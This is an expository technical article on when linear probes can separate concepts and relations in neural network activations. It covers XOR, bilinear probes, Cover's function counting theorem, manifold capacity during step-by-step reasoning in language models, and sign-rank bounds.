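# Linear separability of concepts and pairwise relations in neural network representations

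## What it means for a linear probe to separate a concept or a relation

A set of points, each labelled yes or no, is linearly separable when a flat boundary has every yes on one side and every no on the other. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. In research on neural networks, the points are vectors that a network computes between its input and its output. The labels can record a concept (or feature), which is a property that each input has or lacks, such as being in French. They can also record a relation, which holds or fails for each ordered pair of items. For example, "is the capital of" holds for Paris and France but not for Rome and France. How many concepts or relations flat boundaries can separate in vectors of a given size is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one about trained networks.

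### Activation vectors and linear probes

An activation vector is the list of d numbers that a network computes for an input at one layer. The transformer, the usual architecture for language models, has one such vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes this vector as a residual stream, the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer gets its input by applying a linear transformation to the stream, then adds its output back to the stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

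A linear probe consists of a weight vector w and a threshold t. It classifies an activation vector x as positive when the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d exceeds t. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed using probes of this kind to study image classifiers, fitting a linear classifier to each layer's activations without changing the network. Those probes distinguished many categories, and the probe defined here is the simplest case, with only two.

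Suppose four sentences have activation vectors with two coordinates, each vector of length one, and take w = (0.8, −0.6).

| Sentence | Activation vector | In French? | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | yes | 0.80 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | yes | 0.28 |
| C | (0, 1) | no | −0.60 |
| D | (−0.6, 0.8) | no | −0.96 |

With t = 0 the probe is right on all four sentences, so the concept is linearly separable on this set. Since w also has length one, the gap between a sentence's weighted sum and the threshold is its distance from the boundary. The smallest such distance, with all vectors scaled to length one, is the margin, written γ. Here it is 0.28, at sentence B. Lowering the threshold to −0.16 puts B and C each 0.44 from the boundary. No other line could do much better, because B and C are about 0.894 apart and a line between them cannot be more than half that distance from both. A wide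 margin matters in practice because small errors in the vectors then don't change the probe's answers.

If we add a fifth sentence, also French, at (−0.3, 0.9), halfway between C and D, its weighted sum is −0.78, the average of theirs. Its sum is the average of theirs under any choice of weights, so a linear probe that classifies both C and D as not French must also classify the fifth sentence as not French. The French sentences are therefore no longer linearly separable from the others.

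A claim of separability always applies to a stated set of inputs. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such a claim is testable only when it also names the model, the place in the model and the feature. Their definition includes a tolerance for error, which is zero for exact separation. They treat separately the question of whether the network uses the feature to produce its output, which a probe cannot settle because it shows only that the feature can be read from the representation.

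### Four points that no line separates

The averaging argument also shows that no line can separate XOR ("exclusive or"), the best-known example of a concept that is not linearly separable. Let the first coordinate be 1 when a sentence is in French and 0 otherwise, and let the second be 1 when it is a question and 0 otherwise. XOR holds when exactly one of the two properties does, so it is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

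A probe with weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy four conditions at once:

- at (1, 0), w₁ > t;
- at (0, 1), w₂ > t;
- at (0, 0), 0 ≤ t;
- at (1, 1), w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least zero, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. The two yes points sit at opposite corners of a square, and the two no points sit at the other two corners. The square's diagonals share a midpoint, which would have to lie on both sides of the boundary.

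Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate lets a flat boundary separate the two classes. The points become (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). With weights (1, 1, −2), the weighted sums are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and a threshold of 0.5 separates them. The product adds no information, because it can be computed from the first two coordinates. Whether trained language models compute such products has to be tested by experiment.

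A probe measures the format of information more than its amount. Alain and Bengio note that, by a theorem of information theory, no layer can contain more information about the right answer than the layer before it. Yet their probes improved with depth. On ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into categories, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last. That comparison slightly overstates the effect of depth, because the later blocks also gave the probes more numbers to work with (256 at the start, 2,048 at the end). But the error also fell, from 0.77 to 0.51, across the six blocks that all supplied 1,024 numbers.

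### Three ways to read a relation

A pairwise relation on n items can be written as an n-by-n table of yes/no entries. Papers commonly write a single entry as a triplet. For example, *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) writes "Paris is the capital city of France" as ("Paris", "capital city of", "France"). Holding one item fixed turns a relation into a concept. "Is the capital of France" is a property of Paris but not of Rome, and an ordinary probe on the city's vector could read it. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) builds a strict definition on this idea. A model can be linearly probed for a query (for example, "Is this sentence about the past, the present or the future?") when a linear classifier on the vector for the sentence alone exactly reproduces the probabilities the model would give after both the sentence and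 the query. Reading the relation for all pairs at once takes more than an ordinary probe on one item's vector, and the literature has three ways to do it.

One way to probe a relation is to make a single vector for the pair and put a linear probe on it. The simplest method joins the two items' vectors x and y end to end, which gives 2d numbers. The probe then computes u·x + v·y for two weight vectors u and v, so each item adds a fixed amount whatever its partner is. Such a probe cannot represent the relation "has the same nationality as". If a and b are people of different nationalities, the scores of (a, a) and (b, b) must exceed the threshold, and the scores of (a, b) and (b, a) must not. But the two pairs of scores have the same sum, because both include each person's contribution in each position exactly once, so the XOR contradiction arises again. Subtracting one vector from the other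 does not help, since a probe on the difference is the special case u = −v. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, that joined vectors lie in a space of pairs, whereas the geometry of interest is that of the space where the model places single words. The restriction to fixed contributions does not apply if the network has already combined the two items, as it may have done in the activation vector of a later token, after both names have appeared.

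The bilinear score includes interactions between the two items. It equals x·Wy, where W is a d × d matrix of weights, and the probe predicts that the relation holds when the score exceeds a threshold. Because x·Wy is the sum of W_ij x_i y_j over all i and j, a bilinear score is a linear probe on the d² products x_i y_j. Products also made XOR linearly separable. For example, suppose a has the vector (1, 0), b has the vector (0, 1), and W is the identity matrix. Then (a, a) and (b, b) score 1, while (a, b) and (b, a) score 0, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly separates the "same nationality" pairs from the others.

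Cao and colleagues describe this geometrically. When the first item x is fixed, the score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of y, with weight vector Wᵀx (Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged). Each first item therefore has its own flat boundary among the candidates for second item, and the same matrix generates all of these boundaries. Their probe has one matrix for each of several relations, such as "is a kind of" and "is the opposite of", and picks the relation with the highest score, so it tests whether the relations can be told apart more than whether each relation's score exceeds a threshold.

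Transformers also compute bilinear scores in their attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. A head gives each pair of positions a score that governs how much information flows between them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this score, before the head converts scores into proportions, is a bilinear function of the residual stream at the two positions. A head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so the rank of its W is at most that number.

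The remaining approach maps the first item's vector to the second's. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) approximate o by Ws + b, where W is a matrix and b is a vector. Here s is the vector of the subject (Miles Davis) at an intermediate layer, and o is the final-layer vector from which the model produces the object (trumpet). They compute W from the derivative of the network's own computation from s to o, averaged over eight examples, rather than fitting it to labelled answers. They then multiply it by a constant because the raw derivative understates the change. The map succeeds on a new subject when Ws + b decodes to the same first token as the full network's output. If W is the identity, the map only adds b, so the relation is a fixed displacement.

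A linear map gives one output for each subject, so it suits relations with a single right answer, such as the capital of a country, better than those with several, such as the children of a person. If decoding picks the candidate vector u with the largest inner product with Ws + b, it ranks candidates by u·Ws + u·b, which is a bilinear score plus a constant for each candidate. The right answer then has to score higher than the other candidates but need not clear a common threshold.

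The choice of method can determine the result. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained small transformers on facts about 1,000 invented families and applied a bilinear probe, a linear map and a fixed shift to the same activations. In a model that had learned to infer family relations missing from its training data, the bilinear probe was right more than 95% of the time at its best layer, while the linear map and the shift stayed near or below chance, which was one in three. The comparison was uneven, though, because the bilinear probe fitted a full matrix for each relation to labelled pairs drawn from 1,250 people, while the linear map came from derivatives at ten examples.

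### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Much of the literature makes a further assumption about the form of a network's vectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when every feature has a fixed direction and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The paper lists one advantage of such features as being "linearly accessible", since a neuron in the next layer can pick one out in a single step.

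*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the vector is a weighted sum x = z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m, where z_i is the value of feature i and a_i is its representation vector. Linear accessibility means that every feature has a probe vector b_i such that b_i·x is within a small error ε of z_i for every input in the stated set. If the values are 0 and 1 and ε is less than a half, a threshold at one half separates inputs with the feature from those without it. Separation alone is a weaker condition, because b_i·x can take any value on the correct side of the threshold.

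Their illustration has two features, "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors are not perpendicular. For example, let a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8). A happy text with no cat in it has the vector (0.6, 0.8). Using a_cat as the probe for "cat" would give 0.6 for this text instead of 0. Such a contribution from other active features is called interference. The probe b_cat = (1, −0.75) avoids it, because it gives 1 on a_cat and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 on a_happy. Likewise, b_happy = (0, 1.25) gives 0 on a_cat and 1 on a_happy. When both features are present, the vector is (1.6, 0.8), and both probes give 1. To avoid interference, each probe must be perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector, but the two representation vectors need not be perpendicular to each other.

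Probes can exactly cancel interference between features only when there are at least as many dimensions as features, so in a plane they can do this for at most two features. Beyond that limit, some interference remains. Elhage and colleagues use the term "superposition" for storing more features than there are dimensions.

Features can be represented linearly even when a linear probe cannot separate them. For example, three yes-or-no features can be represented on a single line, with the numbers 1, 2 and 4 as their directions. Their eight combinations give the numbers from 0 to 7, so a lookup table recovers all three features perfectly. A linear probe in one dimension can only check whether a number is above or below some threshold. That works for the feature with direction 4, but not for the feature with direction 1, which is present only at 1, 3, 5 and 7. Conversely, a concept can be separable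 without being represented linearly, as in sentences A to D above, which are separable for "French" although their vectors are not multiples of any one French direction.

### What "how many concepts?" can mean

Under these definitions, the labels, the vectors, and the rule the network uses to form the vectors can all vary. Holding different ones fixed gives different questions.

A fixed set of n activation vectors, each with d coordinates, can be labeled yes or no in 2ⁿ ways. The number of these labelings that linear probes can fit affects what a successful probe proves. If nearly all of them are linearly separable, then separating the French sentences from the rest is no evidence that the network has organised them by language. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with too many parameters may overfit, which would make its results meaningless.

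One can also fix the labels and choose the vectors freely. The labels form a sign matrix, a table with a row for each input, a column for each concept and +1 or −1 in each cell. Each column has its own probe, but all the probes use the same vectors. The sign rank of the table is the minimum number of dimensions in which some placement of the inputs makes every column separable at once, apart from a small adjustment for thresholds. It is defined as the smallest rank of any real matrix whose entries have the same signs as the table. (The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions its rows span.) For a relation, rows and columns both stand for items, and the bilinear score replaces the separate probes. The sign rank does not determine whether training would find such a placement or how thin the margin would be.

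The third version requires the network to represent features linearly. Each activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features active in that input, so the m feature directions determine every activation vector. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are required for every feature to be linearly accessible when at most k features are active at a time. This version allows much less freedom than an arbitrary table, in which the vector for each input can be set separately. For example, 1,000 yes-or-no features with at most three active give 166,667,501 possible inputs. Under linear representation, only the 1,000 feature directions can be set, and the probes must be right on the sums for all of those inputs.

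## How many labelings of a fixed set of activations a linear probe can fit

Linear probes can usually fit only some of the 2ⁿ labelings of n fixed activation vectors. Cover's function counting theorem gives the exact number. It is named after the information theorist Thomas Cover, who applied it to pattern recognition in a 1965 paper.

### Cover's formula

The simplest version covers probes with a threshold of zero, whose boundaries pass through the origin. It also requires the vectors to be in general position, which means that no vector is a weighted sum of d − 1 or fewer of the others. The number of labelings that these probes can fit is then

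L(n, d) = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n − 1. As long as the vectors are in general position, their exact locations make no difference.

Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the result to the 19th-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli, who proved it as a count of regions of space. The two versions are equivalent because each activation vector x cuts the space of weight vectors w in half, according to the sign of w·x. The n cuts divide that space into regions. Two weight vectors give the data the same labels exactly when they lie in the same region, so there are as many labelings as regions.

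Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one vector at a time. Each labeling of the first n vectors that a probe can fit extends to the new vector in either one or two ways. It extends in two ways if one of the boundaries that fit it passes through the new vector, because a slight tilt can then put that vector on either side. Otherwise it extends in only one way. Forcing the boundary through a given vector removes one dimension, so L(n, d−1) of the labelings extend in two ways. This gives L(n+1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d−1). Since a single vector can always have either label, L(1, d) = 2, and the rest of the table follows.

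| n | All labelings | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 10 | 22 |
| 6 | 64 | 2 | 12 | 32 |

For example, the 14 in the last column is the 8 above it plus the 6 to the left of that 8.

Allowing any threshold is equivalent to adding one dimension, because if we append the number 1 to every activation vector, the weight on that constant replaces the threshold. Ordinary probes on points in a plane therefore correspond to the column for d = 3, and they can fit 14 of the 16 labelings of four points. When the points are the corners of a square, the two labelings they cannot fit are XOR and its opposite.

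### Why half the labelings are separable at n = 2d

The share of labelings that are separable is L(n, d)/2ⁿ, which equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d − 1 heads. When n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up at most d − 1 times. Each is equally likely to be that one, so the share is one half. In the table, for example, 32 of the 64 labelings of six vectors in three dimensions are separable.

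Beyond that point the share falls, and falls faster in higher dimensions, because the expected number of heads grows in proportion to n while the typical variation around it grows only with the square root of n. With three times as many vectors as dimensions, the separable share is 14% for d = 3, 3% for d = 10 and a few in a billion for d = 100. For d = 4,096, a common width for language models, the share is about 98% at 8,000 vectors and about 1% at 8,400.

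The formula also gives the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of linear probes. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that, in at least one arrangement, the family can label in every possible way. When n is at most d, the sum in Cover's formula includes every nonzero term and L(n, d) equals 2ⁿ. When n = d + 1, the sum misses one term, which equals 1, so exactly two labelings fail. No other arrangement of d + 1 points allows more labelings, so the VC dimension is d for probes through the origin and d + 1 for probes with a threshold. Learning theory uses the VC dimension to bound the gap between a classifier's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data, but the bounds are uninformative unless the examples far outnumber the VC dimension. Some labelings fail as soon as n exceeds the VC dimension, but almost all remain separable until n gets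 close to 2d.

### What perfect training accuracy proves

Suppose a researcher fits a probe for "in French" to 4,000 activation vectors of 4,096 dimensions, and it classifies them all correctly. If the vectors are in general position, some probe would fit any other labels equally well, including labels chosen by tossing a coin. Perfect separation of these 4,000 sentences is therefore no evidence that the network represents French. Researchers have to test the probe on new sentences, where a probe fitted to random labels would be correct about half the time. They also use control tasks, in which they fit the same kind of probe to arbitrary labels. With 20,000 sentences, by contrast, a random labeling would have almost no chance of being separable.

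Cover's formula overstates the number of separable labelings when the vectors are not in general position. If two inputs have identical activation vectors, no probe can give them different labels. If one vector lies midway between two others, a linear probe can't label it yes and the other two no. A bilinear score uses vectors of products, which are also not in general position, so the formula gives only an upper bound for relations.

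The formula also doesn't identify which labelings are separable, and some remain so far beyond n = 2d. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) shows that, for a broad class of random vectors, the number of vectors can grow exponentially with the dimension while each one remains linearly separable from all the others, with high probability. For example, suppose each coordinate is +1/√d or −1/√d at random, and a probe uses one of the vectors as its weights. The probe's weighted sum is 1 for that vector and typically about 1/√d in magnitude for any other, which is 1/64 for d = 4,096, so a threshold of one half separates them. The chance that a given pair of vectors violates this threshold is at most e⁻⁵¹², or about 10⁻²²², so the method would almost certainly work for every vector in a set of 10¹⁰⁰. A probe for a property that only one or two inputs have can therefore succeed on its training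 data even when there are far more inputs than dimensions.

An invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't affect which labelings a linear probe can fit. In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) study a measure of partial separability. It is the number of inputs without a concept that a flat boundary must let in to keep every input with the concept, relative to the number of inputs with it. They prove that shifts and invertible linear maps, alone or combined, don't change this measure. So only a network's nonlinear steps can make an inseparable concept separable.

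### A check on trained language models

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, checked how often real activation vectors are perfectly separable. They used six datasets of human-written text, each labeled for one concept, such as whether a headline is sarcastic. For each text, they took the last token's vector at each of 28 layers. For each of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer, they standardized the coordinates and fitted a linear classifier three times, each time with a different, very heavy penalty for training errors. In 152 combinations (90.5%), at least one of the three fits made no errors on the training set, so they counted these as separable. A second algorithm, the perceptron, reached zero errors in 144 combinations within 2,000 passes through the data.

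Gao and colleagues call the result a diagnostic signal rather than a definitive certificate, because the fitting procedure gave convergence warnings in a sizeable fraction of runs. This caveat applies mainly to the 16 failures. Any boundary that makes no errors proves that the training set is separable, but a procedure that stopped too early may have missed a boundary that exists. The perceptron can similarly miss a boundary if stopped early, since it can need a very large number of passes when the margin is small.

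Separability on the training set is weak evidence of how well probes work on new text. The next table compares the results of the separability check with the accuracy of the paper's own probe on held-out examples. Accuracy is for the best layer, chosen on separate validation data, and is given as a range across six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

| Dataset | Separable layers, of 28 | Held-out accuracy |
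|---|---|---|
| Cities (statements about cities) | 26 | 98.8–99.9% |
| STSA (sentiment) | 26 | 93.2–94.8% |
| Sarcasm (news headlines) | 28 | 89.6–96.5% |
| CounterFact (factual statements) | 22 | 80.0–90.9% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 26 | 74.1–79.0% |
| Common (general claims) | 24 | 71.6–74.6% |

Cities and HateXplain have the same number of separable layers, yet their held-out accuracies differ by at least 19 percentage points. CounterFact has the fewest separable layers, but its probes generalize better than those for HateXplain or Common.

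Separability also creates a practical problem for logistic regression, the method behind many linear probes. Once a boundary classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always reduces the loss, so no finite set of weights is best. Gao and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large weights and choose its strength on validation data. Tuning the penalty this way raised held-out accuracy at the best layer by an average of 3.08 points over a fixed penalty. When many boundaries fit the training data, the choice among them affects how well the probe does on new data.

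They also report that held-out accuracy depends mainly on the ratio of examples to dimensions, the quantity that matters in Cover's formula, rather than on the number of examples. In 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, a predictor based on their theory followed the rise and fall of accuracy as they varied the number of examples, with a median rank correlation of 0.86. But the dimension was fixed within each combination, so the ratio and the number of examples changed together. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that accuracy depends on the ratio rather than the number of examples.

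### Manifold capacity

Cover's formula treats each activation vector as a point that could have any label. But a concept usually assigns the same label to a whole cloud of vectors, such as those for all French sentences. Neuroscientists call such a cloud a manifold; one example is the set of brain responses to one object seen from many angles. A 2018 theory by SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky extends Cover's result from points to clouds. Manifold capacity is the number of clouds per dimension at which a random assignment of labels to whole clouds has an even chance of being separable. It equals 2 when each cloud is a single point, as in Cover's formula, and falls as the clouds get larger or spread out in more directions.

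*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) applies the theory to one concept at a time, which gives two clouds of activations, one for yes and one for no. N* is the smallest number of randomly chosen dimensions in which the two clouds are still separable, and the capacity is 2/N*. A high capacity therefore means that the clouds stay separable when most of the dimensions are removed.

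Their calculation of N* has three steps:

1. Multiply every vector labeled no by −1. A probe through the origin now has to give a positive weighted sum for every vector.
2. Form the cone of all sums of these vectors with weights that are zero or positive.
3. Project random vectors, with coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, onto the cone. N* is the average squared length of the projections.

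In the earlier example of French sentences, the cone for sentences A to D is a wedge of about 127 degrees, so N* is about 1.2 and the capacity is about 1.66. Adding the fifth sentence, which made the classes inseparable, widens the cone until it fills the plane, so N* rises to 2 and the capacity falls to 1.

Random labels provide a baseline: N* averages n/2 over all labelings of n linearly independent vectors, which matches Cover's result that half the labelings are separable in n/2 dimensions. For 256 vectors, the average is 128 dimensions, or a capacity of about 0.016. A probe could fit any of these labelings perfectly in the full space, so training accuracy would be 100% for both random labels and real concepts. Capacity can distinguish the two without a trained probe or held-out examples.

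Capacity also differs from a probe's accuracy on held-out data. A probe can be accurate by finding the one direction in which the two clouds differ, even if they overlap in every other direction. A small random subspace would mostly miss that direction, so the capacity would be low. Capacity is high when the difference between the clouds is large compared with the variation within them.

### Capacity during step-by-step reasoning

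Chun and colleagues used this measure to track intermediate answers while language models reasoned in writing. The models' main task was to evaluate nested logical expressions such as "((True and False) or (True xor True))". Each expression forms a tree in which every node combines the answers of two nodes below it. There were 256 expressions, and the largest trees had 31 nodes to solve. The main model, a small open-weight model called Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, got 99.2% of the final answers right when it worked through the nodes in order, but only 59% when it had to answer immediately.

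The prompt made the model write in a fixed format, so the researchers could compare its activation vectors at the same stage of each solution. For example, they took the vector at the colon after "Result", just before the model wrote a node's answer. At each stage, they divided the 256 vectors into two clouds by the correct answer for a given node and computed the capacity.

At layer 20, the capacity for a node rose while the model was solving it, peaked just before the answer appeared, and then dropped quickly to near the random baseline. It peaked again, at a lower level, when the model used that answer to solve the node above. The accuracy of linear probes fitted to the same activations also peaked during the computation, but it remained above 90% while the model solved the next two nodes. The appendix reports this accuracy on test data, so overfitting to the training examples doesn't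 explain the difference.

Chun and colleagues describe the difference as one between retaining information and having it ready for use. They propose that the model moves a finished answer out of the dimensions it uses for computation, so that the answer doesn't interfere with the next step. Another explanation for the second peak is that the model was about to write the earlier answers again. To test this, they changed the prompt so that the model no longer wrote the earlier answers when it combined them, and the peak remained. In a stricter version that hid the whole logical expression, the nodes that the model solved correctly also tended to have higher capacity. These results support a link between capacity and computation, but they are correlations. The experiments did not alter the activations to test whether lowering a node's capacity would make the model's later answers wrong.

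The same pattern appeared in a task closer to ordinary language. The model read a paragraph about an applicant, compared facts such as age and income with thresholds, and combined the results into a decision on eligibility. Ministral got all 256 decisions right in the fixed format. When it could write its reasoning more freely, it got 83.2% right and the peaks were still there. The peaks also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b on the logic task, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the freer eligibility task, where it got only 64.8% of the decisions right. These models are small or medium-sized, and both tasks have a fixed tree structure, so open-ended reasoning may work differently.

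The directions that separate the answers suggest how a model can handle a large tree in few dimensions. When the model combined two answers, the left answer was separable along nearly the same direction wherever the two nodes were in the tree, and so was the right answer, along a different direction. The new answer needs one more direction, so each step needs at least three dimensions. By two estimates, the vectors occupied about 10 dimensions throughout the reasoning. Chun and colleagues conclude that the model makes a few answers highly separable at a time, instead of keeping every answer in the tree that way at once.

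## Sign rank and margin: the dimensions needed to separate every concept at once

Cover's formula takes the activation vectors as given, but training sets a network's vectors and could in principle put them anywhere. How few dimensions would then be enough to make every concept in a table linearly separable at the same time?

### From probes to the rank of a matrix

A sign matrix records which input has which concept. Let x_i be the activation vector for input i, and let w_j be the weight vector of the probe for concept j. If the activation vectors are the rows of a matrix X with d columns, and the weight vectors are the columns of a matrix W with d rows, then the entry of XW in row i and column j is the weighted sum w_j·x_i. With thresholds of zero, all the probes are right exactly when every entry of XW has the same sign as the corresponding entry of the sign matrix.

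The rank of XW is at most d. Conversely, any matrix of rank d can be written as a product of this form, whose factors contain the activation vectors and the probes. The smallest number of dimensions needed to separate every concept is therefore the smallest rank of any matrix with the right signs, which is called the sign rank.

One extra coordinate can replace the thresholds, as with Cover's formula, so using thresholds reduces the number of dimensions needed by at most one. Ordinary probes, which have thresholds, therefore need either as many dimensions as the sign rank or one fewer.

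### Few concepts per input

Alon, Frankl and Rödl used polynomials to show in 1985 that if each input has at most k concepts, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to separate every concept, no matter how many inputs and concepts there are.

Start with k = 1. Number the concepts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let input j have concept j and no other. The expression 1/4 − (t − j)² equals 1/4 when t = j and is at most −3/4 at every other whole number, so its sign is right for every concept. Multiplied out, it is (1/4 − j²) + 2j·t − t². We can read this as a weighted sum:

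- input j gets the activation vector (1/4 − j², 2j, −1);
- concept i gets the weight vector (1, i, i²).

The weighted sum is then 1/4 − (i − j)². For the first four inputs and concepts, the scores are as follows.

| Input | Activation vector | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.75, 2, −1) | 0.25 | −0.75 | −3.75 | −8.75 |
| 2 | (−3.75, 4, −1) | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −3.75 |
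| 3 | (−8.75, 6, −1) | −3.75 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | (−15.75, 8, −1) | −8.75 | −3.75 | −0.75 | 0.25 |

The same construction works for a million concepts, still in three dimensions. Since the last coordinate is −1 for every input, we can drop it and give concept i the threshold i² instead, which leaves two dimensions. The remaining points (1/4 − j², 2j) lie on a parabola, so a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest.

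For larger k, we multiply squares. An input with concepts 3 and 7 gets the polynomial 1/4 − (t − 3)²(t − 7)². It equals 1/4 at 3 and 7. At any other whole number the product of squares is at least 1, so the value is at most −3/4. Its five coefficients become the input's activation vector, and the probe for concept i is (1, i, i², i³, i⁴). In general the polynomial has degree 2k and therefore 2k + 1 coefficients. If an input has fewer than k concepts, we fill the gaps with a dummy concept numbered 0. The coefficient of the highest power is then always −1, so 2k dimensions are enough if the probes have thresholds.

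In the earlier example of 1,000 features with at most three active at once, seven dimensions are enough to make every feature separable on all 166,667,501 possible inputs. If the probes have thresholds, six are enough.

No arrangement with thresholds of zero can use fewer than 2k + 1 dimensions if the table includes every possible set of k concepts and there are at least 3k + 1 concepts. This follows from a result in Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff's *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015). Suppose that 2k dimensions were enough. Any 2k + 1 weight vectors w_i in 2k dimensions are linearly dependent, so there are numbers a_i, not all zero, for which the sum of the a_i w_i is the zero vector. We can flip all the signs if necessary so that at most k of these numbers are positive. Some input x therefore has exactly those concepts, out of the 2k + 1, for which a_i is positive (the rest of its k concepts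 lie outside this group). For that input, w_i·x is positive wherever a_i is positive and negative wherever a_i is negative. The sum of the a_i(w_i·x) is then greater than zero, which is a contradiction because the a_i w_i add up to the zero vector.

The sign rank of this table is therefore exactly 2k + 1, and ordinary probes need exactly 2k dimensions.

### Tables that need many dimensions

Inputs with few concepts are an easy case, but a counting argument shows that most tables are much harder. Paturi and Simon (1986) credit the argument to Alon, Frankl and Rödl and sketch it in a paper on communication between two people. One person knows which row of the table an entry is in, the other knows which column, and they exchange bits until they can guess the entry with better than even odds. The number of bits they need is the base-2 logarithm of the sign rank, to within one bit.

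There are 2 to the power n² n-by-n tables of signs. An arrangement in d dimensions has only 2nd coordinates (d for each input and d for each probe), and each score is a degree-two polynomial in those coordinates. Warren's theorem limits the number of sign patterns these polynomials can produce to (4en/d) to the power 2nd, where e is about 2.718. With d = n/16, the limit is about 2 to the power 0.93n², a share of all tables that approaches zero as n grows. So for large n, most n-by-n tables need more than n/16 dimensions. Alon, Frankl and Rödl obtained the constant 1/32 rather than 1/16.

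Cover's formula gives an upper limit on the dimensions needed for the same tables. If d is slightly more than n/2, almost every labeling of n vectors in general position is separable, and so few fail that all n columns of a random table are usually separable at once. For n = 65,536, about 33,500 dimensions are enough for any placement of the inputs in general position, and the counting argument rules out 4,096. Choosing the placement to suit a random table can therefore reduce the number of dimensions by a factor of about eight at most.

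The counting argument does not identify any particular hard table, but a bound that Jürgen Forster published in 2002 can. It works well on Hadamard tables, which are square tables of +1 and −1 whose columns are all perpendicular. Parity concepts form one such table. If b yes-or-no facts describe each input, there are 2ᵇ possible inputs. Each subset of the facts defines a concept, "an even number of these facts hold". XOR is the opposite of the concept for a pair of facts. There are also 2ᵇ of these concepts, so the table is square. Any two of them agree on exactly half of the inputs, so their columns are perpendicular.

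Forster proved that the sign rank of an n-by-n sign matrix A is at least n/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. A Hadamard table stretches every vector by √n, so its sign rank is at least √n. With 24 facts, there are 16,777,216 inputs and as many parity concepts, so separating all the concepts takes at least 4,096 dimensions.

The proof has three steps.

1. Scale all the vectors to length one and change coordinates so that the weight vectors spread evenly in all directions. This means that for any x of length one, the average of (w_j·x)² over the concepts is 1/d. Forster showed that a linear change of coordinates can always achieve this, after a tiny nudge to put the vectors in general position, and none of these adjustments changes the sign of a score.
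2. Each score now lies between −1 and 1, so its size is at least its square, and the average size of the scores is at least 1/d. Since each score has the same sign as its entry in A, the average of score times entry is also at least 1/d.
3. The same average can be at most ‖A‖/n, because A can only stretch vectors by a factor of ‖A‖. Therefore 1/d ≤ ‖A‖/n, which rearranges to d ≥ n/‖A‖.

The last step also limits the margin. If every score is at least γ away from zero on the correct side, the average in the second step is at least γ, so γ ≤ ‖A‖/n in any number of dimensions. For the 24 facts, the margin cannot exceed 1/4,096. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, prove a more general form of this bound, with different weights for the table's entries.

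### Why VC dimension is not enough

The VC dimension of a table is the largest number of inputs that its concepts label in every possible way. The sign rank is never less than this number, because probes through the origin in d dimensions have VC dimension d. But the sign rank can be far greater, so the VC dimension can be a poor estimate of it.

Alon and colleagues worked out how much greater the sign rank can be than the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is 1, the sign rank is at most 3. The table in which input j has only concept j reaches that limit. Its VC dimension is 1 because no concept holds for two inputs, but its sign rank is 3. If the VC dimension is 2, the sign rank of an n-by-n table can be as high as about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

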